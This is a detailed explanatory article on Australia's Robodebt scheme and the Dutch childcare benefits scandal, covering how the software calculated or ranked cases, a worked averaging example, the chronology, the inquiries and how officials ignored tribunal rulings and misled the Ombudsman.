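# Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as mass harm from automated decisions

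## The two schemes and how they used automation

Robodebt is the common name for a program the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to raise debts against people who had received welfare payments. Software compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. If the two differed and the person gave no accepted explanation, the program calculated a debt by income averaging. This method spreads a person's earnings for all or part of a year evenly over fortnights and treats the result as what the person earned in each one. Australian law did not allow debts on that basis. In July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

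The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration pays a childcare benefit to working and studying parents. In the childcare benefits scandal, which covered roughly the same years as Robodebt and some years before, it reclaimed this benefit on a large scale and wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. It classed some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. This figure counts the people given that label, not everyone the scandal harmed, and is not directly comparable with the Australian figure.

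People cite both cases to argue for rules requiring a human decision once an automated process affects enough people. They argue that each decision was too small to attract attention, that software made huge numbers of them, and that a person with authority would have seen the problem. Whether the cases support this argument depends a good deal on what the software did, and it did rather different things in the two countries.

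### How each benefit produced debts

Australians receive income support through Centrelink, which the Department of Human Services ran during the Robodebt years. Recipients report their income every fortnight, and Centrelink uses the report to calculate their payment. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry, explains that payments fall as income rises above a threshold. The Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to what the person actually earned in that fortnight. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), this is because the payments exist to support people in the periods when they need it. A student who earns well over the summer and nothing in May should therefore get help in May.

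The design makes honest mistakes easy. Casual earnings vary, and an employer's pay period may not line up with the Centrelink fortnight. Peter Whiteford writes on Austaxpolicy that many people outside standard full-time work are unlikely to have stable earnings all year, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. If a recipient reported too little and Centrelink overpaid them as a result, the difference could become a debt.

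The department had for years looked for such overpayments by comparing its own records with those of the Australian Taxation Office. Employers had to give the tax office only an annual figure for each employee, so a mismatch between the totals could not show which fortnight was wrong, or whether any was. Before Robodebt, staff therefore treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, contacted the employer. In 2009–10, according to the Parliament of Australia chapter, the recipient or employer could show for about a quarter of the discrepancies that Centrelink had paid the right amount.

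Under the Dutch childcare benefit scheme, parents buy care from a registered centre or childminder, and the tax authority reimburses part of the cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that part ranges from a third for families with high incomes to 96 per cent for those with low incomes. Parents must pay the rest and be able to prove that they did. The authority pays its share in advance, based on the parents' estimate of the coming year's costs, and calculates the final amount afterwards.

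Suppose parents expect to spend €10,000 on childcare and qualify for 90 per cent, so they receive €9,000. If they use only €9,000 worth of care, their entitlement is €8,100 and they owe €900, although nobody has done anything wrong. Many ordinary events have this effect. The government site Netherlands Worldwide tells parents to report, among other things, a change in working hours or income, a new partner or flatmate, another child, and a move from daycare to out-of-school care. Parents who received too little get a supplementary payment at settlement.

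According to *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of the first of two Dutch parliamentary investigations, the authority worked with an inadequate computer system until 2011. Until then, it could verify claims only after it had awarded the benefit, sometimes as long as five years later. A parent might therefore make the same mistake for several years before learning of it.

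An Australian who reported correctly every fortnight should have owed nothing, while a Dutch parent could report everything correctly and still owe money. But letters asking for money back were routine in both systems, which probably made wrongful debts harder for both officials and recipients to notice. Dutch debts were so large because of the full-repayment rule, under which the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit when parents could not prove some part of the costs or of their own contribution.

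### Three uses of software

"Automated decision" here means a decision with legal effect on a person that software makes from data and rules without an official judging the case. Only some of the software in the two schemes made such decisions.

Robodebt used software to calculate debts by fixed rules. If a former recipient had moved house and never saw the department's letter, the program took the employer's figure for their earnings from the tax data, averaged it over the period the employer had given, and compared the result with the recipient's old fortnightly reports. It then raised a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty, without any official needing to open the file. The designers intended this because the savings they had promised depended on keeping staff out of the process. The letter also reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to show that no debt existed. Previously,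 the department had looked for evidence of one.

The Dutch authority used software to rank applications for checking. From 2013, its risk-scoring model gave each application or renewal points for certain characteristics and added them up. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official, who could ask for more documents, reclaim the benefit or label the parent a fraudster. Under Amnesty International's definitions, this second route is "semi-automated" because a human takes part. The fully automated decisions were therefore favourable to parents, and an official handled any demand for repayment that followed a high score. However, Amnesty International also reports that selection by the model led immediately to a suspension of payments, which makes this division less clear.

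Both countries also used software for bulk administration, meaning the letters, offsets and collections that follow a decision. When Robodebt's online system went into full operation in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. Its staff had previously reviewed that many people in a year. Centrelink could recover a debt from a current recipient by deducting up to 15 per cent of each benefit payment. For a former recipient, it could intercept a tax refund or pass the debt to a collection agency. The Dutch authority had automated the granting, paying and reclaiming of childcare benefit, and it also treated parents in batches. Where it suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, its officials decided, without a model's recommendation, to stop benefits for the organisation's parents as a group and check them afterwards.

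Robodebt's calculation was arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. The Dutch model, which the Venice Commission calls artificial intelligence, adjusted itself by learning from past correct and incorrect applications, but it only produced a score. Unlike today's language models, neither system could take in and respond to a parent's explanation or a recipient's account of a lost payslip.

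### Two kinds of review, and a threshold

People who call for human review of automated decisions can mean either case-level or rule-level review. In case-level review, an official or tribunal examines the decision in one person's case. An Australian who disputed a Robodebt could ask for this from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set the debt aside. In rule-level review, someone with authority examines the rule or program that produces all the decisions. Australia's Solicitor-General did this in September 2019, when he advised on whether averaged tax data could prove a debt at all.

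A scale threshold is a stated quantity, such as the number of people a process affects or the total money at stake, above which a law or policy requires a human decision. The definition doesn't specify whether a person must review each case or the rule applied to all of them. At their old pace, Australian compliance staff would have needed a year to review one week of Robodebt notices case by case. A single review of the rule would have covered every notice, provided the reviewer asked the right question and somebody acted on the answer.

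### Chronology

Robodebt's official name changed several times. The dates of its successive versions come from the *Letters Patent* that set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the main Australian inquiry, and most other details come from the commission's report.

- February to May 2015: The Department of Human Services put the proposal to ministers on 12 February. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, and the government announced it in the May budget.
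- April to July 2015: A pilot began, and a manual version followed from 1 July. Staff still handled the files, but they already relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond.
- July to September 2016: The online system started with a limited release and went into full operation in September.
- December 2016 to April 2017: Newspapers and welfare organisations reported large numbers of wrong debts. The department brought in a revised version in February, and the program continued.
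- Around 30 September 2018: A third online version replaced the second.
- September to November 2019: The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone, and the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect in a case brought by one recipient.
- 2020: The government promised to refund or cancel the debts, and in November it settled a class action.

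The Dutch case has no such clear beginning and end, because only a way of enforcing the childcare benefit began and ended, and the benefit itself still exists.

- 2005: Childcare benefit started. Parliament passed the general law on means-tested benefits without a general hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases.
- 2009: While investigating suspected fraud at childminding agencies, the tax authority adopted the full-repayment rule. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, later upheld it.
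- 2013: News broke that a gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits through false addresses. The authority stepped up its checks, adopted the risk-scoring model and formed a special team to pursue the organisers of fraud.
- 9 August 2017: The National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose childcare benefit the authority had stopped.
- 23 October 2019: The Council of State reversed its position and required the authority to act proportionately.
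- 15 January 2021: The cabinet resigned over the affair. By then the recovery operation, which assesses and compensates affected parents, had been running since the previous year.

The Dutch full-repayment rule is four years older than the risk-scoring model. In Australia, staff were raising debts from tax data about a year before the online system existed, although the department had intended to automate from the start.

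### The inquiries

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies in Australia, investigated Robodebt on his own initiative and reported in April 2017. A Senate committee took evidence on the online system that year. A later Senate inquiry ended in May 2022 with the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), which argued for a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses.

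A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme on 18 August 2022 under Catherine Holmes. The commission had to find out who designed the scheme and why, how the government handled concerns about its legality and fairness, how it used private debt collectors, how much the scheme cost, and how it harmed people. It also had to concentrate on decisions by people in senior positions. It reported on 7 July 2023 and referred six people to a new federal integrity agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's investigation, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), began in April 2025 and found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. The agency examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and left the scheme as a whole to the Royal Commission.

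In the Netherlands, an advisory committee on the administration of benefits reported in November 2019 and March 2020, and the Data Protection Authority published its findings on the use of applicants' nationality in July 2020. Parliament's first investigation, by the 2020 committee, ran from 2 July to 17 December 2020. It asked what ministers and top officials had known about the hard line against parents, and why the policy lasted so long. Its remit expressly excluded blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality, so a lack of detail about the risk-scoring model in its findings would not be evidence that the model mattered little.

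The second parliamentary investigation filled some of that gap. Parliament established it on 3 February 2022 to examine how the government combats fraud and how this affects citizens, focusing on discriminatory risk profiles and data sharing. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"; House of Representatives of the States General, 2024), appeared on 26 February 2024 and covers social security and benefits generally.

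Several of these documents draw on one another, so where they agree, they may be repeating a single source. The Venice Commission took its facts largely from an English translation of the 2020 committee's report and declined to establish causal links itself. Amnesty International relied heavily on the Data Protection Authority for its description of the model.

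## How Robodebt calculated debts from averaged income

The Department of Human Services told the Ombudsman's office that it had averaged tax data in some cases since the early 1980s, decades before Robodebt began in 2015. Averaging was a last resort until Robodebt made it the usual way to calculate a debt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) gives the fullest description of the process. Glenn wrote it as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, and the Royal Commission later found that department staff had a good deal of input into it. This casts more doubt on the report's conclusion that the debts were accurate than on its description of the steps, which agrees with the commission's on the main points.

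### Matching the records

Each year the department sent the tax office a file listing everyone who had received income support, with their names, birth dates and past addresses. The tax office sent back the earnings that employers had reported for the people it could identify. Software then cleaned up the data, ignored trivial differences such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in an employer's name, and compared the totals with what recipients had declared. This left roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year that the department considered likely overpayments. It ranked them by the size of the gap and how long the person had received benefits.

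Glenn was satisfied that Robodebt changed none of this. But it increased the number of discrepancies the department pursued. Staff had previously checked only the top 20,000 or so because checking more cost too much. Robodebt covered the whole list and went back to 2010–11, the first year for which the department had stored its results. The cabinet proposal included 866,857 cases from the first three years alone. The Royal Commission doubted that much money remained to be found in these cases, since staff had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably found most of the money overpaid.

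The data matching itself created some discrepancies. If a recipient had declared earnings from "Maccas" and the tax data listed the company's proper name, the program could record the income as two jobs and count it twice. An officer could have resolved this by looking up the business number or asking the recipient.

### What officers did, and what the program did instead

Under the old process, compliance officers sent the recipient a legal notice requiring payslips or similar documents. If that failed, they used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They then entered the actual pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Internal guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The guidelines also explained that averaging income from a part-year job over 12 months would give a wrong result if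 the person should have received the full benefit for the rest of the year.

The department dropped most of this in two stages, as Glenn's account shows.

| | Until mid-2015 | Manual version, from July 2015 | Online version, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 in the first year | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Request to the recipient | Legal notice requiring documents | Letter asking them to ring | Letter asking them to log on |
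| Who obtained old pay records | The recipient, then the officer | The recipient | The recipient |
| If the records were missing | Officer averaged as a last resort | Officer averaged | Software averaged |

In the manual version, the department had already stopped using employers' payroll records, its best check on the tax data. But everyone who responded still spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. Glenn thought that when the department planned the online version, it failed to see how much this conversation mattered.

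### From the letter to the debt

The online system sent its first letter to the recipient's account on myGov, the government's web portal, or to their last known address. Many recipients had left the benefit system years earlier. The letter gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their employment income, and a reminder followed after 14 days if they had not. The first letter gave no telephone number for the compliance team. According to the Royal Commission, staff had left it out on purpose, drawing on "behavioural insights", to make people respond online.

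What the software did next depended on the response:

- If the person did not go online, it spread the earnings in the tax data evenly over the period of employment that the employer had given, calculated any debt and sent a notice.
- If the person confirmed the tax office's figure, it did the same.
- If the person entered their pay for some fortnights only, it averaged the remaining income over the remaining fortnights.
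- If the person entered their pay for every fortnight, it used those amounts, provided they fell within set tolerances. Otherwise an officer looked at the case and could ask for payslips.

People who confirmed the figure had little chance of knowing what would follow. Mr S, a complainant in Glenn's report, had worked casual shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He accepted the annual total because it was correct. The program averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. Another complainant, Ms D, had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but couldn't work out how to enter fortnightly earnings. Her debt was A$2,203.24 until a staff member recalculated it from the payslips as A$332.21.

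The department had good reason to expect that most debts would rest on averages. In 2015 it had tried the approach on about 2,600 people, with staff doing the work. Only 40 per cent of them made contact after the letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. That leaves about 80 per cent whose cases turned on the tax data alone. The results of the online system were close to this: by 27 January 2017, the Royal Commission reports, 76 per cent of those subject to it, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. (These figures imply a total of about 131,000. Glenn counts 126,571 people who received debt notices from the system in 2016, so the percentage probably refers to people with debts and not to everyone who got a letter.)

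The pilot also found that 69.6 per cent of cases ended in a debt, and that the average debt was A$2,546.21. Those numbers are useful for predicting revenue, but they don't show how much of the money people actually owed. Reviewers had decided only eight of the 45 appeals when the department wrote up the results, and had changed the outcome in seven, mostly by small amounts. The Royal Commission found that the department went ahead with the full online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual version.

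### A worked example

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. The full benefit is A$530 a fortnight. Under the income test, the first A$104 earned in a fortnight (the "free area") does not reduce the benefit. Each dollar from there to A$254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. These benefit and income test amounts are assumed, since the real ones differ between payments and change over time. The example also leaves out concessions that let recipients keep more of their earnings.

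This person correctly declares no income while on benefit. The employer has reported A$26,000 for the year, so the match shows a gap of A$26,000. If the employer gave the whole financial year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
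| Benefit paid | None | A$530 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$530 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant | A$7.40 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$522.60 |

The reduction of A$522.60 consists of A$75 for the band between A$104 and A$254 (150 × 0.5) and A$447.60 for the earnings above A$254 (746 × 0.6). Over 13 fortnights, the reductions add up to a calculated debt of A$6,793.80, although the true debt is zero. With the 10 per cent recovery fee, the person would be charged A$7,473.18.

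The result depended on the employment dates the employer reported. If the employer had reported that the job ended after 13 fortnights, the program would have spread the A$26,000 over those fortnights only, assigned nothing to the period on benefit, and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even with accurate start and end dates, the calculation could be wrong. Glenn describes a student who works two weeks for the same employer in each holiday. The employer may report one continuous period, and averaging then assigns income to all the weeks of study in between.

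Deanna Amato, who brought the 2019 Federal Court case, had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and received a student payment in the second. She told the Royal Commission, in evidence that Austaxpolicy quotes, that it was "really obvious" the department had averaged her income over the whole year. In Glenn's report, a woman he calls Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there until the following June. Her debt was A$5,874.53. When she challenged it, an officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked the full year, although the department's own files showed that Centrelink had rung the employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left. Centrelink eventually reduced the debt to zero.

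### When averaging works and when it doesn't

Averaging gives the right answer when a person earns the same amount in every fortnight of the averaged period. It can also give the right total when a person is on benefit all year and their earnings vary within a single band of the income test. If a person's earnings alternate between A$400 and A$600 a fortnight, the correct benefit reductions are A$162.60 and A$282.60, a total of A$445.20. Averaging assigns A$500 to both fortnights and reduces the benefit by A$222.60 each time, which gives the same total.

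This works only if the program sets underpayments in some fortnights against overpayments in others. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a process that looked for fortnights in which averaged income exceeded reported income and demanded repayment for those. Under that process, if this person's file entered the scheme, for example because of a mismatched employer name, they could get a debt of A$60 for every A$400 fortnight.

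Even with offsetting, averaging gives the wrong result once earnings cross a threshold. Someone on benefit all year who alternates between earning A$200 and nothing should lose A$48 of benefit every second fortnight. Their average of A$100 is inside the free area, so averaging finds no reduction, an understatement of A$624 over the year. Averaging can also overstate the reduction. A person who alternates between A$1,600 and nothing is entitled to no benefit in one fortnight and the full A$530 in the next. Averaging assigns A$800 to both fortnights, which leaves them with A$127.40 in each, or A$254.80 for the pair. Over a year, they appear to have been overpaid A$3,577.60.

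Glenn also found that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. The department had not modelled over- and under-calculation, so how often each happened is unknown. He lists five people whose combined debts fell by more than 90 per cent, from A$16,211.04 to A$1,209.79, when staff reassessed them. These cases show how large the error could be for one person, but the ratio can't be applied to the whole scheme, because all five had complained and people with inflated debts had more reason to complain.

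### How irregular were recipients' earnings?

Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, answered questions from the Royal Commission, including how often people move between benefits and work, in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). He used data that the Department of Social Services gave the commission. The data run from 2010–11 to 2018–19 and include the payments that about 91 per cent of the people under review between 2016 and 2019 had received.

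Few people with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. In his summary on Austaxpolicy, Whiteford puts the share at less than 3 per cent for youth payments, about 5 per cent for the unemployment payment Newstart and the student payment Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Among those with variable income, more than 90 per cent had periods when they earned at least A$100 a fortnight more or less than their average, and for more than 80 per cent the difference exceeded A$200. In the top band of the example above, a difference of A$200 in assessed income changes the benefit by A$120.

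Many people also moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Anyone who joined after losing a job was at risk of the error in the worked example.

These figures are a strong argument against treating averaged income as evidence, since the assumption behind averaging was false for more than nine in ten people with earnings. They don't show what share of debts were too high, because irregular earnings can raise or lower the result and sometimes leave the total unchanged. Whiteford also pointed out that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. People who did what the government wanted were therefore more likely to have the kind of earnings that averaging got wrong. "We have known this for a long time,"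 he told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### Twenty thousand a year, twenty thousand a week

Accounts of Robodebt often say that it went from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, but they do not always make clear that these figures count cases opened rather than debts. The annual figure is the number of files that staff investigated, and the weekly figure is the number of initial letters, each of which opened a case and asked the person to explain a discrepancy.

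The department's plan for 783,000 cases in 2016–17 fits this reading. That is about 39 times the old annual figure, and nearly 20,000 cases a week over the roughly 40 weeks from the September launch to the end of June.

The number of debts grew by less, but still sharply. In the last years for which Glenn gives data, between 17 and 26 per cent of discrepancies under the manual process ended without a debt. If that held for 20,000 files, staff were raising about 15,000 to 16,500 debts a year. The online system sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, nearly all of them in the four months after the full launch. They were only about 8 per cent of everyone who received a Centrelink debt notice that year.

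Journalists sometimes treated the letters as debts. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) mentioned a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or around 4,000 of 20,000 "debt collection notices" a week. Glenn objected that the 20 per cent were people who had received a letter, given an explanation and turned out to owe nothing. He found it reassuring that the proportion was about the same as under the manual process.

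He was right about what the figure measured, but it gives little reassurance. In the manual process, the debts that remained after people had explained themselves were usually based on payslips or payroll records. In the online system, most were based on averages that nobody had checked, and the 20 per cent did not include wrong debts against people who never replied. The online system was also processing lower-risk files, where Glenn himself expected more of the discrepancies to turn out not to be debts. A similar share of cleared cases could therefore mean that the new process was failing to clear many people whom the old one would have cleared.

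### The burden of proof and the recovery fee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes a change in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it was prepared to base decisions on. Recipients now bore the burden of proof.

People often could not provide the proof of income that the department asked for. The letters asked about jobs from up to six years earlier. When the online system began, the department's website told people to keep employment records for six months, and the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep theirs for two years. Some employers had closed, changed payroll systems or paid in cash. Others were the person's former partner, in some cases a violent one. Staff told several complainants that they had to provide payslips, although the department had always accepted bank statements when nothing else was available.

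Unlike a former casual worker, the department had the legal power to make an employer hand over payroll records. It stopped using this power because the requests took staff time, and Glenn lists the change among the scheme's main efficiencies. He considered it unreasonable and unfair to expect people to find evidence that was several years old or that they had no means of getting. Relying on people to find this evidence also made the debts less reliable, since a person's failure to find a payslip from 2011 is not evidence of what they earned.

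By law, the department added a 10 per cent recovery fee to a debt if the person had not supplied details of their earnings, or had supplied false ones knowingly or recklessly, and had no reasonable excuse. Officers had previously decided whether to charge the fee. The online system instead asked people whether any "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare their income correctly, and added the fee if they answered no or did not answer.

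Someone who had declared everything correctly would naturally answer no. The question also came before recipients knew there would be a debt, so they had little reason to think about excuses. As the Royal Commission pointed out, charging the fee presupposed that the recipient had broken a reporting duty, and proving this should have required stronger evidence than the debt itself. Averaging could not show that a person had misreported income in any particular fortnight.

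### More staff contact, but still averaging

Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, lists four versions of the scheme after the pilot. The first was manual. The department paused the second, the Online Compliance Intervention, in January 2017. Employment Income Confirmation followed in February 2017, and Check and Update Past Income in 2018.

The February 2017 changes dealt with many of the complaints. The department sent first letters by registered post, included the compliance team's number, and gave people 28 days from receipt to reply. Staff tried to phone people who hadn't finished the process after a second reminder. The system accepted bank statements and estimated gross pay from the net amounts. An officer took over when someone disputed any part of the assessment, had no payslips or bank statements, or had complicated income such as compensation payments.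 The department no longer automatically charged the recovery fee to people who engaged with the system, though Glenn's report is inconsistent on what happened to those who didn't.

Glenn made eight recommendations, including that the department explain averaging clearly and resume using its legal powers to get evidence for people who had genuinely tried and failed to get it themselves. He did not recommend that the department stop averaging. In a follow-up investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the recommendations.

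The department also had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, which the Royal Commission took as a sign that the online component had failed. The later versions restored some of the contact with officers that the 2016 system had removed, so people who responded had a better chance of replacing the average with real figures. If someone did not respond, the program still averaged their tax data and raised a debt, a practice that continued until November 2019.

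## Why successful appeals did not stop Robodebt

Officials knew about the legal problem with income averaging before ministers approved Robodebt in March 2015. Tribunal members then rejected averaged debts in hundreds of separate cases while the scheme continued. No court declared such a debt invalid until November 2019.

### The advice of 2014

The Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The two departments met on 14 October 2014 to discuss the many data mismatches that Human Services lacked the staff to pursue. Two Social Services officers who attended meetings that month later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission what they had thought of the plan. One had found it laughable and the other had wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services.

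David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote on 7 November that averaging "does not accord with legislation, which specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly". He couldn't see how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt this way, or how anyone could defend the decision in court when Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. He also warned that Social Services could not let any averaged debt reach a tribunal.

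Five days later his colleague Murray Kimber told several officials, including Serena Wilson, soon to be the deputy secretary for social security, that they would take the idea "off the table" and tell Human Services once they had formal legal advice. The advice did not arrive until 18 December, when a departmental lawyer wrote a single sentence saying that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This was much more tentative than Mason's advice, and nobody passed it on before Christmas.

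Human Services had meanwhile reached the opposite view with little legal advice. In October, an officer in its compliance branch had circulated a summary concluding that the Social Security Act permitted averaging and that only current policy prevented it. In January 2015, the branch asked the department's lawyers whether it could apply a result automatically when a recipient failed to respond. The lawyers answered that question and two others, but nobody had asked them whether averaging itself was lawful, so they did not consider it.

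A Human Services planning document from December 2014 put the increase in debts from averaging at 13.06 per cent. This is a net figure for a large group of files, so it is a poor guide to any one debt, but it suggests that staff expected averaging to favour the government on balance.

### How the warning dropped out of the Cabinet submission

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and within days asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. Human Services offered him the averaging plan. In its January briefs, the department described an "income smoothing methodology", estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion, and acknowledged that the plan would need a change of policy and possibly of legislation. The Royal Commission found that the minute sent to Morrison on 12 February also referred to the need for legislative change. On 20 February he authorised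 Human Services to develop the proposal with Social Services.

Mark Withnell, the general manager for business integrity at Human Services, then told Kimber and another Social Services official that the online system would not involve averaging. He later admitted to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had always known it would. He had also written the amendments that disguised this. Social Services dropped its objection, and the final submission did not mention averaging. The submission assured ministers that the department would go on assessing income and working out overpayments as before, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

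The Expenditure Review Committee, a group of senior ministers who decide on budget proposals, approved the plan on 25 March 2015. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, and the committee was holding meetings of four to six hours over several weeks. Ministers relied on a checklist that was supposed to show whether a proposal needed legislation. In a December draft, Human Services staff had written that the plan did not, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted a lawyer about this. The final checklist did not mention a need for legislation either.

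People with the authority to refuse Robodebt decided on the scheme as a whole before it affected anyone, but the description they approved left out its central rule.

### What the tribunal could and could not do

Human Services expected appeals to correct wrong debts. Tenille Collins, who worked on the plan in 2014, told the Royal Commission that staff had discussed the risk of inaccurate debts with the department's lawyers. They had agreed that the risk already existed and that internal reviews and appeals "effectively mitigated" it.

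A recipient who lost an internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member would reconsider the facts and the law and make a new decision. Terry Carney, a law professor at the University of Sydney, had served there for almost 40 years when he ruled in March 2017 that using averaging to raise a debt was unlawful. He made the same finding in four more cases that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 decisions from 2016 onward in which the department's use of averaging left the tribunal unsatisfied that a debt was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. The department therefore lost about four in five of these cases, and the Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions in the department's favour had not considered the relevant law.

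Like the complaints to the Ombudsman, these appeals are not a representative sample, and they cover very few of the debts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts, or about 1,450 for every tribunal decision in the Royal Commission's count. Many people had no practical way to appeal. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points out that many former recipients did not know they had a debt, and that the letters did not explain how the department had calculated it. People therefore had to work out that the department had used averaging before they could challenge it.

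Each successful appeal changed only one debt. The tribunal is not a court, and its decisions do not bind officials or other tribunal members in later cases. The next person with the same kind of debt had to bring their own appeal, possibly before a member who accepted averaging. The department should still have taken the tribunal's reasoning seriously, but the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

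The tribunal heard first-tier social security appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. This protected details of people's income, health and families, but it also meant that recipients preparing an appeal, journalists and most lawyers could not find out that hundreds of other recipients had won on the same point. The department was a party to every case and could have read all the decisions.

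### What the department gained by not appealing

If the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the case and the findings would have become public, but it did not appeal his decisions or the similar ones that followed. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could have taken the question there. By accepting each loss, it gave up a single debt, typically of a few thousand dollars, and continued to use averaging on everyone else. The Royal Commission noted that this "shielded" Social Services from the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known how many such decisions there were.

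It is less clear how far this was planned. Mason had foreseen the problem in 2014, warning that Social Services could not let averaged debts reach a tribunal. One official wrote in an email that not appealing a decision that reduced a debt to zero would "open up Pandora's box" (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). But Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, had never read one of the most important rulings of 2017 (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). When a reporter asked Carney whether the department knew it would lose an appeal, he said that this was his speculation.

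ABC News (2023) reported that Cabinet refused to renew Carney's appointment in September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased", because leaving let him criticise Robodebt in public sooner.

His 2018 article in a law journal had more effect on the government than his five rulings. Together with another tribunal decision, it led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm delivered draft advice that the law did not allow the averaging. Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. Holmes thought that, given the draft, they should at least have gone straight to the Solicitor-General, whose advice came about a year later.

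More than a month before Carney's first ruling, nearly 100,000 people already had debts based on averaging. He was therefore too optimistic when he told ABC News that "only a few hundred people" might have been subject to the unlawful scheme if the department had acted on his decisions. But the department could have cancelled those debts nearly three years earlier and avoided raising more.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

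The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017. Unlike a tribunal member, he could examine the scheme as a whole and publish what he found.

His office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department's first reply, on 23 February, left out the advice of December 2014. After a second request, it sent a document on 1 March that combined that advice with a new one. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that officials had put pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In an accompanying explanation, the department made three misleading claims:

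- Human Services had changed how it planned to use averaging after Social Services raised concerns in early 2015.
- Because of this change, Social Services no longer thought that the scheme needed new legislation.
- The 2014 advice was about a different proposal.

The department did not send the instructions it had given its lawyer in 2014, which would have exposed the third claim. The Royal Commission also criticises Human Services staff for avoiding inconvenient requests and for an "alarming readiness to mislead the Ombudsman", according to extracts on the Self Employed Australia site.

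In April 2017 the Ombudsman's office concluded that the system complied with the law and with policy. The office asked again in 2018 whether the system was lawful, and officials replied that averaging relied on the best available evidence and that they used it only when people had not supplied their own information.

The deception doesn't entirely excuse the Ombudsman's office. It had the one-sentence warning from 2014 more than five weeks before it published its report, and it seems to have accepted Social Services' account of why the warning no longer applied. The Royal Commission found it disheartening that checks such as the Ombudsman had been ineffective.

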